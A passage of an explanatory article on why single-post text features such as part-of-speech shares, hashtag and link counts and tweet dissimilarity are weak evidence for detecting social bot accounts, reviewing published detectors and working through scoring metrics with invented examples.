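# The limits of text features in detecting social bots from a single post

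## Social bots, and what it means to judge a single post

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and presents itself as a person. Operators use social bots to advertise, to inflate the apparent following of a politician or brand, to spread rumours, and occasionally for harmless purposes. Computer scientists have worked on detecting them since about 2010, often on Twitter (now X).

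Most detectors use account-level detection, which judges an account by its profile, posting history or contacts. Tweet-level detection uses far less information, since it must determine from a single post whether a bot account published it.

Other writers define "social bot" differently. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, describe an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, consider this slightly too narrow and define the term as any automatic or semi-automatic agent that communicates online for a purpose. Their definition includes customer-service chatbots and Apple's Siri but excludes programs that fix typos on Wikipedia, because those don't communicate with anyone. A literature review, *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric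 Sheep?* (2017), found that some researchers use the term for any account run by an algorithm, while others define a social bot as a potentially harmful adversary.

Many automated accounts don't pretend to be people, so detection is mainly concerned with those that do. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". Good votes outnumbered bad ones, though the study probably undercounts covert bots, which may delete their accounts before they collect the ten votes it required. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label and name their operator in their bio, so accounts that comply can be identified without a classifier.

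### One post or a whole account

Ferrara and colleagues sort the evidence that account-level detectors use into six classes: the network of reposts and mentions around an account, its profile data, statistics on its contacts, and the timing, content and sentiment of its posts. A single post provides a little content and a little sentiment. It can't show a pattern of timing, which takes at least two posts, and it shows almost nothing about the author's contacts. The tweet-level detector in *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (Kudugunta and Ferrara, 2018) uses a tweet's text and its numbers of retweets, replies, favourites, hashtags, links and mentions.

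Some detectors judge a single post partly because collecting an account's history is slow. Account-level methods typically use a few hundred tweets per user, and researchers outside Twitter had to fetch them through its API, the interface for outside programs, under strict rate limits. A new account may also have no history to fetch.

The other big attraction of judging single posts is the supply of training examples. Kudugunta and Ferrara used a public dataset of 3,474 human accounts and 4,912 bot accounts, which provides 8,386 examples if each account counts as one, or 11,834,866 if each tweet does. Neural networks do well with that many examples. But each tweet inherits its label from its account, and a human account contributes about 2,400 tweets on average and a bot account about 700, so there are considerably fewer independent examples than tweets.

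A tweet-level detector could also flag individual posts in a feed, where people see posts one at a time from both genuine accounts and bots. Kudugunta and Ferrara hope to find accounts that mix bot-generated tweets with tweets that a person wrote or the account reposted. But if every tweet from a bot account is labeled a bot tweet in training, the classifier gets no examples of how these tweets differ within one account.

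### Four questions behind the word "bot"

Suppose a detector attaches the word "bot" to a post. A reader could take the word as the answer to any of four questions:

- Does software run the account?
- Did software publish this post?
- Did a machine write its text?
- Does the post belong to a coordinated campaign?

Tweet-level detection, as defined above, addresses the question about the account. Readers may have one of the other questions in mind, and the answers can differ even in ordinary cases.

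When a bot reposts a person's joke word for word, software runs the account and publishes the post, but a human wrote the text. A detector that uses only the text gets the same input for the copy as for the original, so it must give both the same label and misclassify one of them, however good the classifier is.

The reverse case is a person who asks a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can write posts on request, for something witty and pastes in the result. A detector that flagged the text as machine-written would be right, but anyone who concluded that the account was a bot would be wrong, because a human runs it and chose to post the text. The same distinction arises in law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not result from a person. The California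 Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have extended this to automated accounts whose actions or posts are the outputs of generative AI, but a committee held the bill in August 2025. Under either definition, the account of the person who pasted in the joke would not seem to be a bot.

Automatic publication and machine authorship often go together. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in a drive against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

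If an employee writes a company post on Monday and schedules a tool to publish it on Thursday, the publication is automated but the authorship is not. The account is not a social bot in the sense used here, however regularly it posts, because it openly belongs to a firm. It is less clear whether an account that schedules everything counts as a bot under the California statute, because its posts are still the result of a person. X has separate rules for automated publication and authorship. Automated accounts may post scheduled news or weather if they don't mention users who haven't asked for it, whereas AI-generated replies need X's prior approval.

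Accounts that a person runs partly by hand are the most awkward case. Grimme and colleagues ran 30 bots on Twitter and found that automatic detectors could not significantly distinguish such hybrids from human users. They argued that the cheapest arrangement at the time was to automate an account's behaviour and leave the writing and conversation to people, though LLMs have since changed the cost of the writing. Under the definition used here, a hybrid that poses as a person is a social bot, so a tweet-level detector is counted as correct when it flags one of the hybrid's posts, even if a person wrote and posted it without any automation.

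None of these cases settles whether the post belongs to a campaign, because coordination is a relation between accounts and a single post shows only one. Knowing whether that account is automated would not settle it either. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared how closely communities of Twitter users coordinated with their members' automation scores from Botometer, an account-level tool. The two were almost completely uncorrelated, although one community did have higher automation scores overall. Bot scores are still the most common proxy for inauthenticity, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), which notes that they produce both false positives and false negatives. Automation and coordination can coincide. In August 2026, X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200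 of which were posting against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

X's own checks assess accounts rather than individual posts. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the "Automated" label may appear on posts as well as on the profile, but it means that no human runs the account. Since October 2026, X has also sent some suspect accounts a "liveness check", which requires the user to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Passing the check proves that a human is present, but it doesn't establish who wrote a particular earlier post or what published it.

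### How to score a detector

A classifier takes features as input, which are numbers computed from a post or an account, such as the count of hashtags or the share of nouns. Researchers give it training data, which are examples with their features and known labels, and it derives a rule that turns features into a score. They then try the rule on separate test data, because a rule can fit its training examples by memorising them. If tweets from one account appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can label test tweets correctly by recognising the account.

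A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Here are invented results for 1,000 test posts:

| | Flagged as bot | Cleared as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post from a bot account | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Post from a human account | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of bot posts that the detector catches, 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged posts that come from bots, 80 of 170, or 0.47, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of human posts that the detector flags, though, and that is only 90 of 900, or 0.10. Ferrara and colleagues regard false positives as the worst kind of error, since a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real user.

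Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.89. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.90. In the dataset that Kudugunta and Ferrara used, 71% of the tweets came from people's accounts, so never flagging would be 71% accurate there. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of bots and the share of humans labeled correctly. It is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 for the detector in the table and 0.50 for one that never flags.

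The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. With TP for the 80 true positives, FN for the 20 false negatives, FP for the 90 false positives and TN for the 810 true negatives, it is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

which gives 0.56 here. The scale runs from -1 (every verdict wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (every verdict right).

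AUC, short for "area under the curve", is computed from the classifier's scores. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random bot post a higher score than a random human post, and 0.5 is chance. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. If someone computes AUC from yes-or-no verdicts, the curve has only one point besides its endpoints and the area shrinks to the balanced accuracy, 0.85 in this example. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, object that AUC carries no information about precision and counts thresholds at which the detector performs badly. They prefer MCC, which is high only when recall, precision and the two corresponding rates for the human class are all high.

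MCC also depends on the share of posts that come from bots. If the same detector keeps its recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.10 but half the posts come from bots, precision rises to 0.89 and MCC to 0.70. If only one post in a hundred comes from a bot, which may be closer to the share in some feeds, the detector flags 107 posts in every thousand, 8 of them correctly, and precision drops to 0.07 and MCC to 0.23. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 throughout. A score from a test set with plenty of bots is therefore a poor guide to how many flags in a real feed would be correct.

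Account-level tools also have trouble identifying bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans, in English and German, for three months. They found that the scores were an imprecise way to estimate bots, especially when the language changed.

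### The claim of 2018

Kudugunta and Ferrara write that detectors which use tweet content tend to rely on part-of-speech tags, hashtag counts or tweet dissimilarity. They add that there are few convincing successes from single observations, and that methods built on the average pattern of tweeting style "have been proven ineffective against more advanced social bots". In the same paper, they report that a neural network achieved 96.33% accuracy from one tweet using the text and the six counts, and 95.53% using the text alone.

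A part-of-speech tag marks a word as a noun, verb, adverb and so on. Tweet dissimilarity measures how much two posts differ, so it is an odd tool for judging a single post. An advanced social bot is one whose profile and posts resemble a person's when each account is viewed on its own. Kudugunta and Ferrara cite a 2017 study by Cresci and colleagues for the word "ineffective". That study examined three groups of such bots, called social spambots, and Kudugunta and Ferrara took their own bot tweets from the same groups.

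Kudugunta and Ferrara apply the word "ineffective" only to methods that average a writer's style. They claim that detectors commonly use part-of-speech tags, hashtag counts and dissimilarity, and that few detectors have done convincingly well on single observations, but they claim nothing more about these features. They did not test part-of-speech tags or dissimilarity themselves, and the number of hashtags is one of the six counts they fed to their own network.

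## Writing style and parts of speech

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, began as a way to analyse literature. People who use it to identify who wrote an anonymous text assume that everyone writes distinctively. Bot detection uses the same measurements but relies on habits that thousands of automated accounts share and people lack, even though many different operators run those accounts.

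A stylometric feature measures an aspect of how a text is written, such as its word length, punctuation or range of vocabulary. A part-of-speech feature is the share of a text's words that belong to one word class, such as nouns, verbs or adverbs.

### From a post to a row of numbers

The invented post "Train late again, so I missed the start of the film lol" has twelve words and 55 characters, about the length of an ordinary tweet under the old 140-character limit. In *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics*, Alonso-Fernandez, Belvisi and colleagues (2020) found an average of 56 characters per tweet across 3,957 English-speaking accounts, not counting links, hashtags, user names and quotations.

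A tokeniser first splits the post into words and punctuation marks. A tagger then assigns each word to a class based on the word and its neighbours. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues use thirteen classes, including one that combines prepositions and conjunctions. If the tagger makes no mistakes, the post has the counts below, and dividing each by twelve gives the shares.

| Word class | Words in the post | Count | Share |
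|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | train, start, film | 3 | 0.25 |
| Determiner | the, the | 2 | 0.17 |
| Preposition or conjunction | so, of | 2 | 0.17 |
| Verb | missed | 1 | 0.08 |
| Adjective | late | 1 | 0.08 |
| Adverb | again | 1 | 0.08 |
| Pronoun | I | 1 | 0.08 |
| Interjection | lol | 1 | 0.08 |

Some researchers keep the raw counts instead of dividing, in which case a longer post scores higher on almost everything.

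Other stylometric features can be computed without a part-of-speech tagger. The post's twelve words have 43 letters, an average of 3.6 per word. Six have three letters or fewer, and none has more than six. The post contains one comma and two capital letters.

The usual measure of vocabulary range is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A 12-word post that uses "the" twice and every other word once has a ratio of 11/12, or 0.92. Almost any short post scores close to 1 because the writer has little room to repeat words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland and colleagues, 2023) uses a moving average. It calculates the ratio inside a window of a fixed number of words, slides the window along the text and averages the results. This makes long texts of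 different lengths comparable, but it requires a text at least as long as the window.

Readability scores have a similar problem. Kovács, Balogh and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling Using Semantic and Syntactic Features*, use the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for easier texts:

$$206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

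The post has twelve words, one sentence and thirteen syllables, so it scores 103.0, slightly above the nominal range of 0 to 100. If the program counts "lol" as three syllables, one for each letter, the score drops to 88.9. One such word would not noticeably change the score of a long article.

To measure sentiment, a program typically looks up each word in a list of scores. If the list gives -1 to "late" and "missed" and +2 to "lol", and the post's other nine words add nothing, the total is zero. The post then counts as neutral, although its writer is fairly clearly annoyed.

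### The sampling error in twelve words

A noun share of 0.25 describes this post exactly. A detector, however, needs to know how the writer usually writes, and twelve words are a small sample of that. If a writer's true noun share is *p* and each word is an independent draw, the standard error of the share measured over *n* words is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a quarter of a writer's words are nouns, the standard error of the measured noun share is 0.125 over 12 words and 0.0125 over 1,200. Such a writer averages three nouns per 12-word post, but will often use two or four, and will use none about 3% of the time.

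Suppose a person's true noun share is 0.25 and a bot's is 0.35, which would be a large difference in style. The best rule for a twelve-word post is to flag it if it has four or more nouns. This catches 65% of the bot's posts but also flags 35% of the person's, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Over 1,200 words, or about a hundred such posts, a cut-off at 0.30 would misclassify either writer less than once in 5,000 attempts.

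Words aren't independent of each other. A noun usually follows "the" sooner or later, which spaces nouns out and makes their share steadier than the formula implies. Topic has the opposite effect. A football line-up is nearly all names, so an account that posts line-ups every week doesn't provide a hundred independent samples. The eight shares also add up to 1, so a higher share of nouns always means a lower share of something else, and together the shares contain less information than eight unrelated measurements would.

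Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tested how sample size affects a related task, identifying which of 93 candidates wrote a set of tweets. They used simple counts of characters, links, mentions, hashtags and quotations, and had 1,000 known tweets per author for comparison. The right author ranked first 79.8% of the time when the unknown sample had 1,000 tweets, and 25.3% of the time when it had 20. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, so even 20 tweets contained a good deal of information. The researchers did not test smaller samples with these features and this amount of comparison text.

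### Tagging errors

The invented post begins with a fragment that has no verb. A tagger could easily take "Train" for a verb, as in an instruction to train late again. The noun share would then fall to 0.17 and the verb share would double. If the tagger also took "lol" for a noun, the noun share would return to 0.25, and neither error would show in that figure. Names cause similar errors, especially when written without capitals, because some, such as "will" and "rose", are also ordinary words. In a post this short, a single mistake moves a share by 0.083, two-thirds of the standard error.

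More text averages out random tagging errors but not systematic ones. A tagger that always labels "lol" as a noun will overstate the noun share of anyone who uses the word, however many of their posts it processes. A classifier can still use this consistent error to detect bots if people write "lol" more often than bots do. But the feature then measures slang rather than nouns, so what it indicates changes as slang changes.

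Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues warn that part-of-speech tagging depends on the language and "unavoidably introduces errors". Gishamer (2019), in *Using Hashtags and POS-Tags for Author Profiling*, had to adapt a standard tagger before using it on tweets. He marked the end of each tweet so that the tagger would recognise a sentence boundary, and he added tags for links, emojis, email addresses, hashtags and user names. The English tagger was trained on blogs, news and comments, and the Spanish one on news and other media, which are less similar to tweets.

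### What the features achieved over many posts

Part-of-speech features were standard in early account-level detectors. Ferrara and colleagues include them in their content class and give the frequency of verbs, nouns and adverbs as examples. *BotOrNot* (2016), which describes the tool later renamed Botometer, states that the tool's content features come "especially" from part-of-speech tagging. Ferrara and colleagues report that this tool, trained on millions of tweets from about 15,000 bots and as many people, reached an AUC above 0.95 with all its feature classes combined. They add that newer and more sophisticated bots might well be harder to detect.

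In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) tested how well content features alone could detect bots. They collected up to 200 tweets from each account, plus up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. For each tweet they computed the count and share of nine parts of speech, then summarised each of these over the account's tweets with eight statistics: the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. This gave 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 features. They used the same eight statistics to summarise the number of words in each tweet and the entropy of its words, a measure of how varied they are. Content and profile data were the two best feature classes, and each gave an AUC above 0.9 when used alone.

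Most of those 144 numbers are useless for a single post. The minimum, maximum, median and mean of one value are all the same, and the other statistics measure spread, which one value doesn't have. That leaves 18 numbers, the count and share of each word class, with all the sampling error described above.

The AUC of 0.9 is also weak evidence about advanced social bots. Varol and colleagues conclude that profile data and content are the most valuable sources for detecting simple bots. When they tested their full model on hand-labeled accounts that included newer bots, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Retraining on both sets of accounts brought it back to 0.94. They don't give a separate figure for content features on the newer bots. They found that the model tended to give high bot scores to people who tweet in several languages, so they added a version that ignores language-dependent features.

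*Lexical Analysis of Automated Accounts on Twitter* (Inuwa-Dutse, Bello and Korkontzelos, 2018) begins with the question of whether a bot or a person posted a given tweet, but its experiments classify accounts, using up to 1,000 tweets from each. The four features are the type-token ratio, the number of contractions such as "don't", the number of emoticons, and a measure the paper calls lexical diversity. Lexical diversity is the number of words left after removing links, user names and very common words from a tweet, divided by the original total. The invented post would score about 0.5 on this measure.

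With these four features alone, their classifier was about 65% accurate on one public dataset, 66% on another, and 86% on a dataset they collected themselves. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the difference, because the second public dataset had about 400 tweets per account and their own had about 800, and both are plenty for stable averages. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels in the public datasets, but their own labels may have made the task easier. One of their criteria for calling an account a bot was that links or hashtags made up more than 70% of its content. Links automatically lower lexical diversity as they define it, so that feature may partly reflect the labelling rule.

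Bots also used more emoticons than people in every dataset, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Lexical diversity was higher for people in the researchers' own dataset but higher for bots among accounts with many followers. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, but only if the accounts it classifies resemble those it was trained on.

Fifty-six teams worked on the same bot-detection problem in 2019 at PAN, a series of text forensics contests. Rangel and Rosso (2019) report in *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* that each system received exactly 100 tweets per author. At twelve words a tweet, that is 1,200 words, the same number as in the calculation above. Half the authors were bots, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The best systems reached 95.95% in English and 93.33% in Spanish.

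Stylistic features account for only part of the systems' accuracy. The winning English system combined word frequencies with statistics such as tweet length and the number of capital letters, links and mentions, while the winning Spanish system used only short sequences of characters and words. A simple baseline that counted 200 common words was already 93.56% accurate in English.

Many of the PAN bots were not designed to pass as people. The organisers took some from older datasets and found others by searching for phrases such as "I'm a bot". Template bots, which fill in a fixed form to announce earthquakes or job offers, were the easiest to detect. On average the English systems misclassified 13% of them, against 30% of the bots that Rangel and Rosso call "advanced". Advanced bots generate text by more elaborate methods, such as Markov chains, which choose each word according to the words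 before it. Some of the worst individual failures involved much simpler bots. Of 53 English systems, 48 mistook an account that automatically tweets quotations about the footballer Lionel Messi for a person, presumably because people had written the quotations.

Two of the teams relied heavily on parts of speech. Kovács and colleagues counted 19 word classes in each tweet, averaged the counts over the 100 tweets, and found that people used more pronouns and adverbs than bots. This difference may reflect genre more than automation. An earthquake announcement, for example, rarely needs "I" or "you", whether a program or a seismologist writes it. Longer tweets could also explain part of the difference, because the team used counts rather than shares. Their complete system, with 159 features, was 99% accurate on the validation data they had set aside but 89.17% on the official test.

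Gishamer tested part-of-speech features most directly. He joined each account's 100 tweets together and used sequences of two or three consecutive tags, such as determiner-noun-verb. A classifier using only these sequences had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96 for English bots and 0.93 for Spanish ones. So with enough text, grammar can separate this kind of bot from people very well. But his tags included links, hashtags and user names, so a bot that ended every tweet with a link would stand out whatever its grammar. The scores also come from held-out training data. On the official test, his full system was 93.5% accurate in English and only 79.2% in Spanish.

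On the combined task of recognising bots and identifying the gender of human authors, adding the tag sequences to a classifier that already used words raised its accuracy by about half a percentage point in English and a tenth of a point in Spanish. The words already contained nearly all the useful information in the tags.

Researchers still compute stylistic features for whole accounts. *Exploring social bots* (Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gathers features from earlier detectors, including nine readability measures for an account's profile description.

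### The evidence on a single post

Kudugunta and Ferrara write that earlier results suggested tweet text alone is "not highly predictive of bot accounts", citing the review by Ferrara and colleagues. The review reports no experiment on tweet text alone, whether from one post or from many. Its closest remark is that profile data are among the most predictive features, which does not show how well text predicts. Varol and colleagues, the five researchers who wrote the review, later found that content features were nearly as useful as profile data. The text of a single post may still be a poor predictor, but the review is not evidence for that.

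Kumarage and colleagues tested stylometric features on single tweets, but to detect machine-written text rather than bot-run accounts. They collected human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19, then fine-tuned GPT-2 and a similar language model on them to generate machine-written tweets. Their features covered word and sentence counts, punctuation, vocabulary range and readability, but not parts of speech.

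A classifier using only stylometric features was 77.1% accurate from one tweet, compared with 71.8% for one using word counts. With twenty tweets, the stylometric classifier reached 95.8%. It was 84.7% accurate on TweepFake, a public dataset of single human and machine-written tweets. Stylometric features can therefore give some evidence of whether a short post is machine-written, at least for text from the generation of language models tested. Text from newer models has different stylistic features.

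The stylometric features also improved a much stronger detector. Kumarage and colleagues added them to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to recognise machine-written tweets, and its accuracy on a single tweet rose from 80.7% to 87.5%. With twenty tweets, the gain was only about one point. Punctuation and the word and sentence counts helped most. Kumarage and colleagues suspect that vocabulary range and readability helped less because these measures need longer texts, as the example post would suggest.

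None of these studies ran a comparable test of part-of-speech features, in which a classifier is given the word-class shares of one post and scored on how well it recognises bot accounts. The sampling error gives good reason to expect weak results, and Gishamer's small gains suggest that tags would add little to a detector that already uses the words. But the strong results all come from about a hundred tweets or more per account, so they can't show whether the same features work on one.

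## Counts of hashtags, links and mentions, and the dissimilarity of tweets

A program can count the hashtags, links and mentions in a post without a part-of-speech tagger, so these counts don't have the tagging errors that affect noun and verb shares. They were also well suited to detecting early spam. A spammer who earns money from clicks usually has to post a link. Hashtags bring the post up in searches for a popular topic, and a mention notifies someone who doesn't follow the account. Spammers also posted the same message many times to reach more people.

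### How operators evade the counts

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, tested how well existing detectors still caught spammers. They collected about 486,000 Twitter accounts, with up to 40 recent tweets from each, and identified 2,060 spammers by their links to malicious sites. They then rebuilt four published detectors, which used link and hashtag counts, the similarity between tweets, and profile data such as follower numbers. The best detector missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst missed about 40%.

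Some of the spammers mixed harmless tweets in with their spam. One posted famous quotations, including a line from the American football coach Vince Lombardi, between links to phishing sites. Others reworded the same message for each tweet, and free tools could generate hundreds of versions.

Yang and colleagues define the robustness of a feature as what it costs a spammer to evade it, minus the profit from doing so. For the share of tweets that contain a link, this is

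$$R=\frac{N}{T}\,c-N\,p$$

where *N* is the number of malicious tweets the spammer wants to post, *T* is the highest share of link tweets that the detector tolerates, *c* is the cost of posting one tweet and *p* is the profit from one malicious tweet. If *N* is 100 and *T* is 0.1, the spammer needs 1,000 tweets in total, 900 of them harmless. Evasion pays as long as a malicious tweet earns more than ten times what a tweet costs to post, and with automatic posting that cost is close to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore rate link, hashtag, reply and similarity features as low in robustness. They didn't measure costs or profits, so the ratings rest on reasoning about incentives.

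In their data, the share of tweets with links and the share with unique links still had the two highest AUCs of 18 features. But the researchers had found the spammers through the links they posted, so link features were almost guaranteed to rank high.

Dilution disguises an account's averages but doesn't change an individual spam tweet, which still contains its link. This helps a tweet-level detector identify the spam tweets. But the detector should also flag the Lombardi quotation, because it too comes from a spam account, and its counts are the same as if a person had posted it.

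An operator can also change the counts of the spam post itself. "Cheap #sunglasses today! #sale", followed by a link, has two hashtags and one link. "Cheap sunglasses on sale today, link in my profile" makes the same offer with no hashtags or links, though fewer people will find it through hashtag searches and fewer will click through. An operator spreading an opinion loses less, since the post can make its point without a link.

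### Dissimilarity and the average human

Clark, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text*, built an account-level detector that uses only the text of tweets. Its first feature is tweet dissimilarity. For two tweets with lengths |*a*| and |*b*| in characters, including spaces,

$$D(a,b)=\frac{|a|+|b|-2\,|\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)|}{|a|+|b|}$$

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of characters that appears in both tweets in the same order, allowing gaps and ignoring case. The result is 0 for identical tweets and 1 for tweets with no characters in common.

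Their example compares "I love Twitter" with "I love to spam". Each has 14 characters, and the longest common subsequence is "I love t", which has 8. So

$$D=\frac{14+14-2\times 8}{14+14}=\frac{12}{28}=\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

One account in the data sent a celebrity the same plea over and over, changing only the number at the end. If two such tweets have 100 characters each and share 97, their dissimilarity is 0.03.

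Rewording quickly raises dissimilarity. One of the spammers that Yang and colleagues found used the phrases "you will get more." and "want get more, you need to check" to promote the same trap. The phrases have 18 and 32 characters and share 10 in order, so their dissimilarity is 30/50, or 0.60. That is higher than the dissimilarity between a tweet about loving Twitter and one about loving to spam.

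For each account, Clark and colleagues average the dissimilarity over every pair of tweets in the sample. With 400 tweets, that means 79,800 pairs.

Their second feature measures how quickly an account runs out of new words. An account's first few tweets consist mostly of words it hasn't used before, and new words become rarer as it tweets more. If *m*ₙ is the average gap, in words, between the *n*th new word and the next, the rate of new words is 1/*m*ₙ, which falls roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −γ. The feature is γ. The researchers estimate γ from the last third of the new words, where a weather bot with a small fixed vocabulary differs most clearly from a person.

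The third feature is the average number of links per tweet. The program counts how often the characters "http:" appear, so it would miss any link that begins with "https:".

Clark and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature among accounts known to be human. They then flagged an account if its value was more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below the human mean. Suppose people average 0.10 links per tweet with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the cutoff is two standard deviations. The method then flags accounts that average more than 0.40 links per tweet, so an operator who puts a link in every third tweet stays below the limit.

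The detector was tested on the 1,000 most active accounts in a sample of tweets with location data from April to July 2014. Two people read each account's tweets and labeled the account as automated if they noticed any automation. With 400 tweets per account, the detector correctly classified 90.32% of the automated accounts and 95.21% of the human accounts. Since it classified 716 human accounts correctly, the sample must have contained about 752 human and 248 automated accounts. The detector therefore wrongly flagged 36 human accounts and missed 24 automated ones.

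These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had tuned the cutoffs on the same 1,000 accounts. In cross-validation, where the test accounts were separate from the training accounts, 50 tweets worked nearly as well as 500. A single feature had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.91, depending on the number of tweets. Links combined with the new-word feature did as well as links combined with dissimilarity, and the new-word feature takes much less computation.

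The detector did worse on a second dataset. Other researchers had collected it with honeypots, which were fake accounts that tweeted to each other to attract bots. The researchers treated accounts that followed the honeypots as bots, and random accounts that Twitter had not suspended as humans. On all the English accounts, the detector caught 86% of the bots but misclassified 22% of the humans.

Clark and colleagues attribute their detector's AUC of 0.84 to wrong labels. Twitter allowed weather and job-advert bots, so some of the accounts labelled human were probably automated. When they labelled a random 1,000 of these accounts by hand, the AUC rose to 0.96. Wrong labels may well explain most of the difference, but the hand-labelling also made the task easier. The readers recognised automation by its structured, repetitive text, which is what the features measure. They would probably have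 labelled an advanced social bot with varied, natural tweets as human, and the detector would then have been marked correct for doing the same.

The method also had trouble with people who occasionally used a program to send a burst of spam. If the sample missed the burst, it contained only tweets written by a person, so the account looked human.

None of this carries over to a single post. The average dissimilarity of *s* tweets divides by the number of pairs, *s*(*s* − 1)/2, which is zero when *s* is 1, so dissimilarity is undefined for one post. A detector could compare the post with posts from other accounts, which would catch copied spam, but it would no longer be judging the post alone. The new-word feature is no more useful, since nearly every word in a twelve-word post is new. Links can still be counted, but a cutoff meant for averages doesn't suit a single count. With the invented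 limit of 0.40, every tweet containing a link would count as automated.

### Six counts from one tweet

Hashtags, links and mentions can be counted in a single post, but the counts have the same sampling problem as word-class shares. Suppose a bot puts a link in 40% of its tweets and a person puts one in 10%. A detector that flags every tweet with a link catches 40% of the bot's tweets and clears 90% of the person's, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Averages over each account's tweets would separate the two easily.

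As a baseline for their neural network, Kudugunta and Ferrara used four standard classifiers to judge single tweets from their six counts alone. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 80%, and AUC from 0.72 to 0.78. A detector that never flagged anything would be 71% accurate, about nine points below the best classifier.

*Behavioural account-based features for filtering out social spammers* argues that the features of one tweet can't detect spam effectively, because a tweet has at most 140 characters. The baseline supports the milder conclusion that six counts provide some evidence about the account, but far too little to rely on.

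Kudugunta and Ferrara give no result for hashtags alone, so the baseline doesn't show how much of that evidence comes from them. Three of the six counts (retweets, replies and favourites) come from readers after the tweet appears. They start at zero, so a detector that judged tweets immediately would have only the hashtags, links and mentions. Similar counts work better when a detector compares many accounts with one another, and their meaning may change again when LLMs write the posts.

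### Resampling and the higher baseline

Kudugunta and Ferrara also tried the four classifiers after resampling the data, which means adding or removing examples to change the balance between classes. The best-known resampling method, SMOTE ("synthetic minority over-sampling technique"), creates artificial examples of the rarer class, which is bots among these tweets.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, set out the rule. SMOTE takes a real example *x*ᵢ from the rarer class, finds its five nearest neighbours in that class, picks one of them, *x*ⱼ, at random, and places a new example somewhere on the line between the two:

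$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

If one bot tweet has two hashtags and its neighbour has four, and each has one link, a λ of 0.5 gives a new example with three hashtags and one link. A λ of 0.3 gives 2.6 hashtags, which no real tweet can have. Balancing the full dataset in this way would take about 4.9 million artificial bot tweets, more than the 3.5 million real ones.

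Kudugunta and Ferrara followed SMOTE with one of two cleaning methods. Edited nearest neighbours (ENN) typically compares each example with its three nearest neighbours and deletes the example if most of them belong to the other class. The second method deletes examples in Tomek links, which are pairs from opposite classes that are each other's nearest neighbour. The table gives accuracy first and AUC second.

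| Classifier | No resampling | SMOTE and ENN | SMOTE and Tomek links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8008 / 0.7633 | 0.9188 / 0.8820 | 0.7666 / 0.7667 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.7625 / 0.7191 | 0.8992 / 0.8860 | 0.7664 / 0.7664 |
| Random forest | 0.8042 / 0.7765 | 0.9233 / 0.8806 | 0.7747 / 0.7748 |
| AdaBoost | 0.7991 / 0.7618 | 0.9234 / 0.9065 | 0.7715 / 0.7716 |

The AUC rose to between 0.88 and 0.91 with SMOTE and ENN, but barely changed with Tomek links for three of the four classifiers. Kudugunta and Ferrara suggest that ENN works better because bot tweets have identical or very similar counts, though they say the difference needs more investigation.

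The higher scores may be meaningless, depending on which data they resampled. Resampling only the training data is legitimate because the test still uses real tweets in their original proportions. Resampling all the data before splitting it into training and test sets causes two problems.

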